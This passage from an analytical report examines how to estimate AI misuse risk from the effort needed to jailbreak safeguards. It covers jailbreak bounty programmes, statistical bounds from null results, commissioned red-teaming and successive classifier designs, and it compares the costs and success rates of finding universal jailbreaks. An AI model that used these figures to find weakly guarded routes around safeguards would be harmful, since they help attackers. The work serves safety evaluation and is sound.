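Converting effort into risk requires six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of them are false. They argue that a developer can make all six conservative, but this is more difficult than it may seem.

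The most doubtful assumption is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. A powerful assistant might lead people to try an attack they would otherwise have thought hopeless, and a published jailbreak might lead more people to try. Suppose that the five-day jailbreak in the example raises the number of attempts from 100 to 200. The expected number of successes is then 18 a year, compared with two without any assistant, so the model adds 16, more than twice the seven in the table. A developer can put in a higher number of attempts to be safe, but can't tell from the red-team results how much higher it should be.

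Safeguards may also deter some people from trying at all. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a theoretical study of open-weight release, assumes that default safeguards deter a share of opportunistic misuse even though skilled users can remove them. Clymer and colleagues' model can represent these people only as attackers who run out of time. SaferAI, an organisation that models AI risks, lets the number of attackers vary. But Murray and colleagues, who developed its method, do not link that number to the chance of success, although they expect more people to try when success is more likely.

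Another assumption is that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unguarded assistant. Real attackers would use the jailbreak only for questions that need it and look up the rest elsewhere. If only a fifth of the requests in the example trigger the safeguards, the recurring delay falls to one day in six, the actor gets 50 days of useful work, and the chance of success rises from 4% to 8%.

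The same assumption can produce absurd results when safeguards are very strong. If evading them takes five days for each day's requests, the actor gets only 10 days of useful work. Under the model, nobody succeeds in under two weeks, so the actor's chance of success is zero, lower than the 2% chance with no assistant. A sensible attacker would carry on without the assistant. The guarded curve should therefore never fall below the curve for attackers with no assistant, or the estimate will count attacks that would have happened anyway as prevented by the safeguards.

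Clymer and colleagues also assume that attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from more. They advise setting that number at an upper bound, to be cautious. In their equation this seems to have the opposite effect whenever each request carries its own evasion cost. If a request costs a tenth of a day and the actor needs 10 a day, the chance of success after 60 days is 4%. If the actor really needs only five a day, the evasion takes half as long per day of work and the chance is 6%. Overestimating the number of requests makes the safeguards look better than they are. (A high number is still the cautious choice for the patching test, where it gives the red team more answers before each retraining.)

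The assumption that attempts are independent causes less error, because expected harm is an average and stays the same whether attacks succeed separately or together. But a shared jailbreak makes it more likely that many attacks succeed in the same year, which matters to a government planning for the worst case.

The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, so it omits cases where the assistant helps an attacker choose a more valuable target. The model has no obvious way to account for money either. An attacker who buys a jailbreak for $5,000 has spent almost no time, so a modeller has to decide how many days of work that sum is worth to the attacker. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate probabilities directly for a similar reason, since a single measure of effort has to combine time, money and knowledge in one unit.

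Finally, the model assumes that nobody can cause large-scale harm in less than two weeks. This may be reasonable for a novice trying to make a biological weapon, but it is much less reasonable for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of 10 trials. They add that if AI systems run attacks on their own, the number of attempts may depend more on what the systems can do than on how many people want to attack. An attacker using such a system might need the jailbreak to work for only one long session. Taking a month to respond is then far too slow, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge, and they leave fast attacks as an open problem.

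Even for slow attacks, the final figure depends on many claims, including that the requests are representative, that the red team is better than real novices, and that the ban test is sound. Murray and colleagues warn that this is a general problem with quantifying safety arguments. If six independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only 74%. Choosing cautious values throughout helps, but Clymer and colleagues worry that developers who are too cautious will raise false alarms and burden themselves unnecessarily. They call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is probably most reliable for comparing two sets of safeguards, since errors in the number of attempts or the harm per success affect both equally.

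### A single factor for access

A simpler approach needs no curves. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a "multiplicative factor representing capability accessibility", which is the same as the access parameter.

A single factor is easy to explain and to combine with the rest of a risk model. It also works for routes that don't involve a search for jailbreaks, such as stealing an employee's login, where a curve of requests against time would make little sense. But it doesn't show how the effect of a safeguard depends on the time an attacker is willing to spend. In the worked example, the five-day jailbreak leaves 88% of the uplift for someone with 60 days. It leaves 75% for someone with 35 days, whose chance of success is 5% with an unguarded assistant and an assumed 1% without one, so no single factor is right for both. Clymer and colleagues'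 method can address this by supplying a different factor for each class of attacker.

SaferAI left the factor out of its December 2025 results, which assume complete access. It said that even the leading models were still vulnerable to jailbreaks, so determined actors could reach most of their capabilities. It also said the factor would become more important as safeguards improved.

That choice was defensible at the time, as long as readers treat the results as an upper limit, but it suited some attackers better than others. SaferAI's nine scenarios range from amateur phishing, in which criminals trick people with fake messages, to espionage by the most capable states. A state will probably keep trying until it finds a jailbreak, but many amateurs will give up. The AI systems of 2025 provided the largest uplift in the amateur phishing scenario, where the argument about determined actors is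 weakest. But a phishing email looks much like ordinary business correspondence, so an amateur may not need a jailbreak to have a model write one.

### Whether the omission still holds

By 2026, the effort needed to evade safeguards depended on the model. FAR.AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but less than $300 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

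A developer estimating how much its own well-guarded model adds to the risk can no longer reasonably set access at 100% for every attacker. An individual with $10,000 could not pay to find a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues' novice, who has up to $30,000, might be able to, but it would take about half the budget or more. A ransomware gang or a state could pay easily, so 100% is still roughly right for them. A published jailbreak removes this cost until the developer fixes it.

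Leaving out the accessibility factor is easier to justify when a government is estimating the total danger to the public, because attackers can switch models. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also stresses this point. If a $300 jailbreak gets past the safeguards of a model that is good enough for the attack, nearly every attacker has access. The factor then matters only for attacks that require the capabilities of the best-guarded models.

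Anthropic describes cybersecurity as a particularly difficult area for safeguards, so assuming full access may remain a fair approximation for cyberattacks for longer than for biological ones. It also notes that there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and has proposed a framework. Until developers adopt a common one, a modeller who knows only that a product has been jailbroken can't tell whether to move the factor by one percentage point or by fifty.

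### Later models that include access

Several risk models published since then include a separate term for access, though none of them measures it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) treats capability and accessibility as separate variables, with accessibility running from 0 for no access to 1 for anonymous, unrestricted download. The more capable, autonomous or consequential a system is, the less access the scheme permits. A regulator chooses the accessibility value, which describes how widely the system is officially released. An attacker's chance of getting in could be much higher, for instance if a system open to only a few customers has weak identity checks.

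The multipliers that Anterola and colleagues use to compare forms of release come closer to the accessibility factor. They also run the calculation backwards, which avoids guessing the multiplier. Starting from their $67.9 billion estimate for public access to Claude Mythos Preview, they calculate that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion, and to 0.74% to keep it below $500 million.

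This gives an auditor a target to test against, and Murray and colleagues recommend working in the same order, first deciding what risk is acceptable, then calculating how effective the safeguards must be, and finally measuring whether they are. The target depends on the estimate of harm, which Anterola and colleagues scale to a yearly cybercrime cost of $500 billion, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Exposure could be as high as about 7% of the public level at the bottom of that range, but only about 0.7% at the top.

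Targets this low are also hard to verify. Suppose every attacker gets in under public access, and exposure depends only on the share who get in under the stricter arrangement. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 1.5%, an auditor would need about 200 independent testers, each with a real attacker's time and money, and all of them would have to fail.

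## Bounties for universal jailbreaks

An auditor would find it hard to hire 200 people to attack a model as seriously as a criminal might, and bounties are the closest substitute. A bounty is a cash reward that a developer offers to outsiders who can defeat its safeguards under set rules. Software companies have long paid for reports of security flaws this way, and some AI developers now do the same for universal jailbreaks, mainly those that would get a model to help with biological or chemical weapons.

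Entrants attack a guarded system, so the result informs the access parameter *a*. Turning "nobody won" into a probability takes care, because the same result can mean both that a lone attacker will probably fail and that somebody among the general public will probably succeed.

### How a bounty works

The terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) are typical. OpenAI invited biology red-teamers it already trusted and considered applications from others. Entrants had to find one prompt that, in a clean chat, would make the model answer all five of OpenAI's biological safety questions without triggering moderation. The first to succeed would earn $25,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial wins. A non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

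In this programme, a jailbreak is therefore universal only if it gets all five questions answered. A prompt that gets four answers earns a partial award at best, although an attacker might look up the fifth. The ban on triggering moderation makes the test more realistic, since real attackers risk losing their accounts.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers bounty

In the best-documented bounty, which was also one of the earliest, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) tested a prototype of the classifiers that Anthropic was developing to guard its models. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people, chosen for available time, experience and ethical judgement. They estimate that 183 participated actively, which they define as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

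Entrants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got the model to answer. The researchers collected answers from a helpful-only model and listed the key information in them. An AI grader then checked each submitted answer against this list, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average helpful-only answer. For most of the programme, entrants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once.

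Nobody timed the participants, so Sharma and colleagues estimated their total hours from usage logs and a survey. They divided the logs into blocks of equal length and counted every block in which a person sent a query. They chose the block length to match the hours that 69 participants reported in the survey. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is the low end of this interval. Participants may have overstated their hours in the survey, which would make the true total lower.

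Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Over 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so a different choice of ten questions could have changed the result.

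The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical as a product. The researchers then built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests, but the bounty hunters had attacked only the prototype, so their failure is evidence about an unusually strict system.

### The public demonstration

Anthropic followed the bounty with a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, which had a different outcome. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares the paper's title, reports the results. Anyone could try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

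Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline one, which needed changes for some questions and part of the answer to the last question. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic reports that the 339 people who passed at least one level spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, and that all 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000. The first figure is the better measure of effort by people with some skill at jailbreaking, although it leaves out anyone who tried hard and never passed a level.

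The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI started its own series in July 2025 with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which asked for one prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept the ten questions and offered $25,000 for a single universal prompt or $10,000 to the first team that succeeded with several. The GPT-5.5 programme, which opened in April 2026, kept the $25,000 reward but cut the questions to five.

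In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the series into a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. The higher reward also applied to GPT-5.5 until testing of that model ended on 27 July. The announcement omits the results of the three earlier rounds, including how many people took part, for how long, and whether anyone won. OpenAI doubled the GPT-5.5 reward less than three weeks before testing ended, which may mean that nobody had claimed it, but this is a guess.

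Few other companies run a similar programme. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Anthropic also has a bounty programme for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. When Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, he received only an automated reply. Because these three companies exclude jailbreaks, the absence of successful claims is not evidence that their models are hard to jailbreak.

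### What a null result shows

Suppose that people searching for universal jailbreaks find them at a steady average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of finding none in *H* hours is then e<sup>−*λH*</sup>. (*H* stands for hours here, not harm.) An unsuccessful search makes high rates implausible, because at a high rate somebody would probably have found one. The usual convention is to rule out any rate at which the search would have failed less than 5% of the time:

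$$e^{-\lambda H} \ge 0.05 \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda \le \frac{\ln 20}{H} \approx \frac{3}{H}$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the discovery rate. For 4,720 hours, it is about 0.00064 finds per hour, or one find every 1,600 hours. A person or group that searches for *n* hours then has a chance of success of at most

$$1 - e^{-3n/H}$$

The table applies this to searches of different lengths, using Sharma and colleagues' central estimate of the hours and both ends of their interval.

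| Hours of search | Highest chance, if the bounty took 4,720 hours | If 3,242 hours | If 7,417 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 6% | 9% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 60% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 99.99% | 98% |

A lone actor who spends 100 hours has at most about a 6% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, which is a useful limit on *a*. But if members of the public spend 10,000 hours between them, about as many as visitors to Anthropic's demonstration spent in a week, the chance that at least one succeeds could be as high as 99.8%.

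Both figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. The bounty is therefore consistent with any chance from 0% to 99.8% that the public would find a universal jailbreak in 10,000 hours. To lower that upper limit to 5%, a developer would need about 584,000 hours of red-teaming without finding one, roughly 124 times as many as the first bounty achieved.

A risk model needs to include both the chance that a novice finds a jailbreak alone and the chance that someone else finds one and publishes it in time for the novice to use. For example, if these chances are 6% and 10% and are independent, the novice's chance of access is 1 − (0.94 × 0.90), or about 15%, most of which comes from other people's work.

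The demonstration and the bounty are consistent, although only the demonstration produced a universal jailbreak. At one find per 3,700 hours, a search of 4,720 hours would still fail 28% of the time, even with equally strong safeguards. The same rate would give a lone actor with 100 hours a chance of about 3%. This is lower than the 6% from the bounty that nobody won, because 3% is a best estimate and 6% is an upper limit. The upper limit from the demonstration is 12%, because a rate based on one find is very uncertain. It would be a mistake to enter the bounty's 6% in a model as the most likely value of *a*.

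### When hours are not interchangeable

The calculation assumes that all searchers are equally skilled, that each hour of search is an independent attempt, and that the safeguards stay the same. The assumption about skill is the least realistic. Suppose that one person in 200 can find a universal jailbreak within a few days and that nobody else ever will. A bounty with 183 participants has a 40% chance of including no such person, in which case nobody would find a universal jailbreak, however many hours they spent. A state or criminal group that recruited such a person would be almost certain to get one.

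Hours of effort are not independent either, because people learn as they go. All four successes in Anthropic's demonstration came in the last two of its seven days. If participants had made equal efforts each day, with a constant chance of success, this would have happened less than 1% of the time. The prize probably increased effort from the third day on, but the pattern also suggests that a successful attack takes preparation.

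This matters because few participants can have searched for very long. The average was about 26 hours in the first bounty and 11 among the 339 people in the demonstration. Counting people instead of hours avoids the problem. If none of 183 participants succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who would succeed with similar effort is about 3/183, or 1.6%. The 6% for a lone actor comes from scaling this bound from 26 hours to 100, assuming that later hours are no more productive than earlier ones. If they are much more productive, the true chance could exceed 6%.

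When attempts by the general public aren't independent, the formula can overestimate or underestimate their success. Thousands of people who all try the same well-known tricks achieve less than it implies, while people who share their partial successes may achieve more.

The result applies only to the system that the participants attacked, because it assumes unchanged safeguards. That prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so the 6% limit can't be applied to a more permissive product. Anthropic has since replaced those classifiers with later versions, which need their own tests.

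### Who enters, and who reports what they find

The applicants Sharma and colleagues selected were probably much better at jailbreaking than a typical novice, so the bound is conservative for novices but not for a well-funded team. Choosing people for their ethical judgement also excludes those who might behave most like real attackers.

A larger problem is that a bounty reveals only the jailbreaks that people report. If someone who finds a universal jailbreak reports it with probability *q*, the absence of reports limits *λq* rather than *λ*, and the upper bound on *λ* becomes 3/(*qH*). For a lone actor with 100 hours, the upper bound rises from 6% to 12% if half of all finders would report, and to 27% if only one in five would.

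The money offered affects both *q* and how much effort people make. The first bounty paid out $95,000, about $20 per hour of work. Even at the highest discovery rate consistent with the null result, someone pursuing only the full $15,000 prize could expect to earn less than $10 an hour. At the same rate, a $50,000 prize would give about $32 an hour. A skilled security researcher can probably earn more elsewhere, so some of the best people may not have entered or may have given up early.

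OpenAI also rewards people who find ordinary software flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product earns a base reward of up to $30,000, while an exceptional one can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. The $50,000 for a biological jailbreak falls between the two base rewards. It is also more than three times the $14,000 that FAR.AI gave as the minimum cost of a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the search could be worthwhile if the two organisations mean the same thing by "universal". A finder with no scruples would care most about what a criminal buyer would pay, which is unknown. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's warning that a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak if legitimate channels don't pay well.

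Secrecy requirements keep other people away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's NDA covers all findings and that Anthropic's programme forbids participants from disclosing even fixed jailbreaks without its consent. Anthropic's separate programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 requires no NDA. Researchers who want public credit may publish on social media instead. Commenters on Hacker News, an online forum for programmers, were largely critical of the GPT-5.5 bounty, and one with relevant interests thought the NDA was too much to ask. A few comments don't show how many capable people stayed away. Gleave also runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and has argued with them over how severe its findings are, so he is not a neutral observer. But the incentive he and Barton-Cooper describe is real, and it lowers *q*.

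Some secrecy is justified because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but want researchers to be free to tell governments and other affected developers about a jailbreak, and to describe their work in general terms after a fix. They say it isn't currently clear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Without a warning, the jailbreak could keep working on that company's model after the first company has fixed its own.

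A modeller who relies on published results will also underestimate access if developers report when nobody wins a bounty but keep successful claims private. Nobody can derive a bound from OpenAI's rounds until the company publishes the hours spent and the outcome.

### How strict grading changes the result

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The reward increased with the number of questions answered, but the headline result includes only complete successes. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain, a lower standard than answering all ten questions.

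The choice of standard makes a large difference. If seven answers had been enough, the nine reports with answers to more than six questions would have counted as finds. That rate of one find per 524 hours would give a lone actor with 100 hours a 17% chance of success. This figure is an estimate, not an upper limit.

Sharma and colleagues reasonably reply that the grader overrated many of those answers, which contained enough expected terms to score well but often lacked the context someone would need to act on them. They also argue that partial success helps little in a long project, since the risk of failure compounds with each step. But this assumes that the attacker can't get the missing answers elsewhere, and a person with some training or a good library may well be able to.

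Graders also make mistakes. In the February demonstration, the AI grader sometimes refused to assess entries because of their content. Anthropic found that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome if it had run the grader again, and it regraded the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth. Even a small error rate is worth checking when a single success determines whether a program reports finding a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers grade entries against rubrics that entrants cannot see, and that a company that promotes its safeguards has a reason to grade strictly. They recommend an independent appeal, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers.

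One entry in the first bounty appeared to be a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues excluded it after tracing it to a mistake in how they had connected the classifier to the model. Excluding it was correct for a study of classifiers, but an estimate of access should count it, because an attacker doesn't care which part of the system fails. With one find in 4,720 hours instead of none, the upper limit on a lone actor's chance of finding a universal jailbreak in 100 hours rises from 6% to nearly 10%.

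### What a successful claim proves

A valid bounty claim proves that at least one person could defeat a particular version of the system with the time and feedback they had. The probability of access for people with similar skill and resources is therefore above zero. The claim does not show whether a novice could do the same, or how many other jailbreaks exist.

A successful claim also shows less about universality than the name suggests. If the target questions were a random sample of the requests an attacker would make, we could be 95% confident that a jailbreak that cleared all five would work on at least 55% of such requests. Clearing ten out of ten would raise this to 74%. The actual evidence is weaker because entrants can adapt a jailbreak to the questions. OpenAI's reduction from ten questions to five therefore makes a successful claim less informative, but it makes a null result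 more informative because it means nobody cleared even the shorter, easier list.

A bounty claim provides little evidence about harm. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft rating scheme for cyber jailbreaks from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The scheme scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it supports, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The first score limits the others, so a jailbreak that adds no capability ranks low however widely it works. A bounty claim is direct evidence only of breadth and, to some extent, ease of discovery. The draft is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

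Once the developer fixes the jailbreak, the bounty claim no longer describes the current system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) commits the company to reproducing each reported jailbreak, fixing it and testing again. How much fixing one reduces access depends on how many other jailbreaks remain. If all were equally easy to find, fixing one of two would halve the discovery rate, while fixing one of 100 would reduce it by 1%.

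Barton-Cooper and Gleave give evidence for both possibilities. They cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, which suggests that fixing them one at a time would achieve little in those two. They also cite methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google, by contrast, has said that such problems take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. A developer can find out which is true of its own model only by running the bounty again after the fix, with the count of hours without a find restarting from zero.

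## Expert red-teaming of deployed classifiers

Developers can't run a new bounty after every fix, and they have limited control over who takes part, so they also commission tests from experts, who may be staff, contractors or government scientists. In May 2025, for example, the UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI describes this as an ongoing collaboration that isn't tied to any one launch.

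### How a commissioned test differs from a bounty

Most of the differences make safeguards look weaker than an ordinary attacker would find them. Commissioned testers are chosen for their skill, so they usually get past the safeguards sooner than a novice would. The developer may also tell them things that no attacker knows, such as how the safeguards work or how it will grade the answers. It usually lets them continue after requests that would get a customer banned. A modeller who uses the testers' time without adjusting it will overstate *a* for novices. The unadjusted figure may be about right for a state, which can hire similar people and keep opening new accounts.

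Commissioned testers also report what they find, which bounty hunters may not, so an unsuccessful search by commissioned testers is better evidence than an equally long one by bounty hunters. In The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a republished New York Times article, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, says that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. A successful search therefore lowers the current risk if the fix works.

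The team's small size has the opposite effect, because thousands of users with different ideas might succeed where five experts fail.

### Anthropic's case for its ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic published its case for a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's policy requires these protections for any model that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections must make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it.

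The human testing behind this case was done mostly on older classifiers. In the February 2025 public challenge, the four people who answered all eight questions each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Applying their methods to new questions took further work. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automated grader, and even after seven successes, the eighth answer took at least three more hours. The effort curve *E*(*r*) therefore kept rising after the main discovery, which helps the defender.

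Anthropic warns that the classifiers it planned to release might be weaker than the ones in these tests, because they were smaller and it wanted them to refuse fewer harmless requests. It therefore ran automated tests on the release candidates, which blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that combined known jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology questions. When Anthropic replayed successful attacks from its earlier bounty, the new classifiers blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming.

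These figures are good evidence that the new classifiers are no worse against old attacks, but weaker evidence about *a*, because an attacker facing a new classifier will look for new attacks. By then, Anthropic's bounty and other red-teaming had found several methods that extracted dangerous information, though most of that information was of poor quality. Anthropic says it had a fix for each method.

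### Whether fixes outpace attackers

Anthropic thought there were no solid statistics for calculating the risk, so it set itself two qualitative requirements instead: to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use such weapons, and to create significant obstacles to them. It thought the most likely way was for a novice to find a published universal jailbreak and use it for weeks or months. It expected an effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on at most 10–20% of days.

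This is an estimate of how often a jailbreak is available, and how much access that gives an attacker depends on how much help they need. Suppose a jailbreak works on a random one day in ten. An attacker with a 60-day project can expect about six days of use, and has a 99.8% chance of at least one. The safeguards would nearly stop a project that needs a month of advice, but would hardly reduce access for one that needs a single day. Anthropic assumes that novices need dozens of answers over a long period, but it admits that someone might get a full plan quickly and then carry it out without the model, and says it can't be confident about how likely this is.

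Anthropic thinks it unlikely that an attacker would use a jailbreak they had found or bought privately, because they would have to get it well before bounty hunters and other researchers found it. To encourage those searches, Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, which it calculates as $520 an hour for a skilled person who needs 50 hours. But most people who search find nothing. At the public challenge's rate of four complete successes in about 3,700 hours, paying $26,000 for each would average $28 an hour.

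If hundreds of jailbreaks exist, bounty hunters may miss the one that an attacker has, but fixing those they find could still block it if the fixes also work against similar methods. To test this, Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty by date, had an AI model write variations on the earlier attacks, and retrained the classifier on them. The share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Retraining took less than an hour and evaluation one or two more, although releasing a new classifier could take days. However, the share of harmless questions that the classifier wrongly blocked in a set about advanced biology rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

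So fixes carry over to attacks the classifier has not seen. However, the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier. Against the retrained one, they would have noticed that their methods no longer worked and tried others, so the rate in real use is probably higher than 0.53%. Anthropic expects that some attacks will get around such fixes entirely and need new kinds of defence, which would take weeks or months to build.

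### The second generation of classifiers

Eight months later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, published *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Further testing had found two kinds of attack that got past the older design, in which one classifier read the user's request and another read the answer. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack also cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%.

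The researchers first replaced the request classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads each request together with the model's answer. This was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run. They then added a lightweight first stage that checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity that takes almost no extra compute. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines both stages' scores.

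Paid outsiders tried to get each version to answer eight target questions. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got the model to answer at least six of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Running cost (older design = 100) | Customer traffic refused |
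|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the final version costs less than a twentieth as much to run as the older design, so a developer can afford to put it on more products. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those requests were presumably dangerous, so the rate of false refusals must be lower. Working biologists probably see far more false refusals than the average customer.

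The evidence that the final version is more secure is weaker than the table suggests. If it were as weak as the older design, and vulnerabilities turned up at random in proportion to queries, there would still be about a 15% chance that it accounted for at most one of the two systems' 14 vulnerabilities. The difference between the final version and the two-stage system could also easily be luck. Pooling the three newer systems gives a firmer result, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against the older design's 13 in 695,000. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The researchers also changed the tests for the last two systems. They replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with grading rubrics, which should have made attacks easier.

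Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version. The formula used for the first bounty gives a lone actor who searches for 100 hours at most a 16% chance of finding one. The new system may well be stronger, but this limit is higher than the first bounty's 6% because people spent less time attacking it. Counting the one high-risk vulnerability as a success gives a best estimate of about 6% for the same search, with an upper limit of 24%.

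The two-stage system is a reason for caution about all such limits. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 queries. Experts working outside the bounty did, although Cunningham and colleagues say that this took substantial effort and automated tools. A modeller with only the bounty results would have set *a* much too low for a well-resourced group.

### Expert hours in government tests

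The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares how long the institute's experts took to find universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The institute counts a jailbreak as universal if it works across a range of malicious requests. The experts needed 10 minutes for the first system, because a publicly known method worked. The second took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method. The jailbreaks performed about equally well.

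The comparison shows that safeguards can improve a great deal in six months, but it doesn't show that they generally do. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and some very recent systems could still be jailbroken with basic, widely available methods. Protection also varied within a single system, and requests outside biology were usually much easier to get answered. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In a public competition, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters more.

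Later figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones. The Indian Express reports that the AI Security Institute's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's then-newest ChatGPT model. This is slightly less than the seven hours in the earlier test, but it doesn't show that safeguards got worse, because hacking requests resemble ordinary security work and are therefore harder to block than requests about biological weapons. The article also says the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini, but doesn't give hours for either. In February 2026, the institute also announced an automated way of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the expert time needed could fall even if safeguards stay the same.

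### What developers reported in late 2026

OpenAI reports refusal rates instead of hours. According to *Path to Astra* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card says the company's confidence comes from offline tests and from jailbreak testing by staff and outsiders. The company also retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and attacked the model with OpenAI's latest automated tools. Like other compliance figures, these refusal rates are weak evidence about access, because an attacker can keep trying.

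Such results can go out of date as soon as the next version is released. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card as saying that the company had seen "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and adjusted how the models respond to high-risk requests. He says this only partly solved the problem. A modeller who applied Astra's September result to GPT-6.2 would have overestimated its protection, at least before the adjustment.

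### From hours to a probability

Suppose experts need seven hours to find a universal jailbreak. To estimate *a* for novices, a modeller must first decide how much longer a novice would take. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption, but the institute expects only that novices would take "far longer" and gives no figure.

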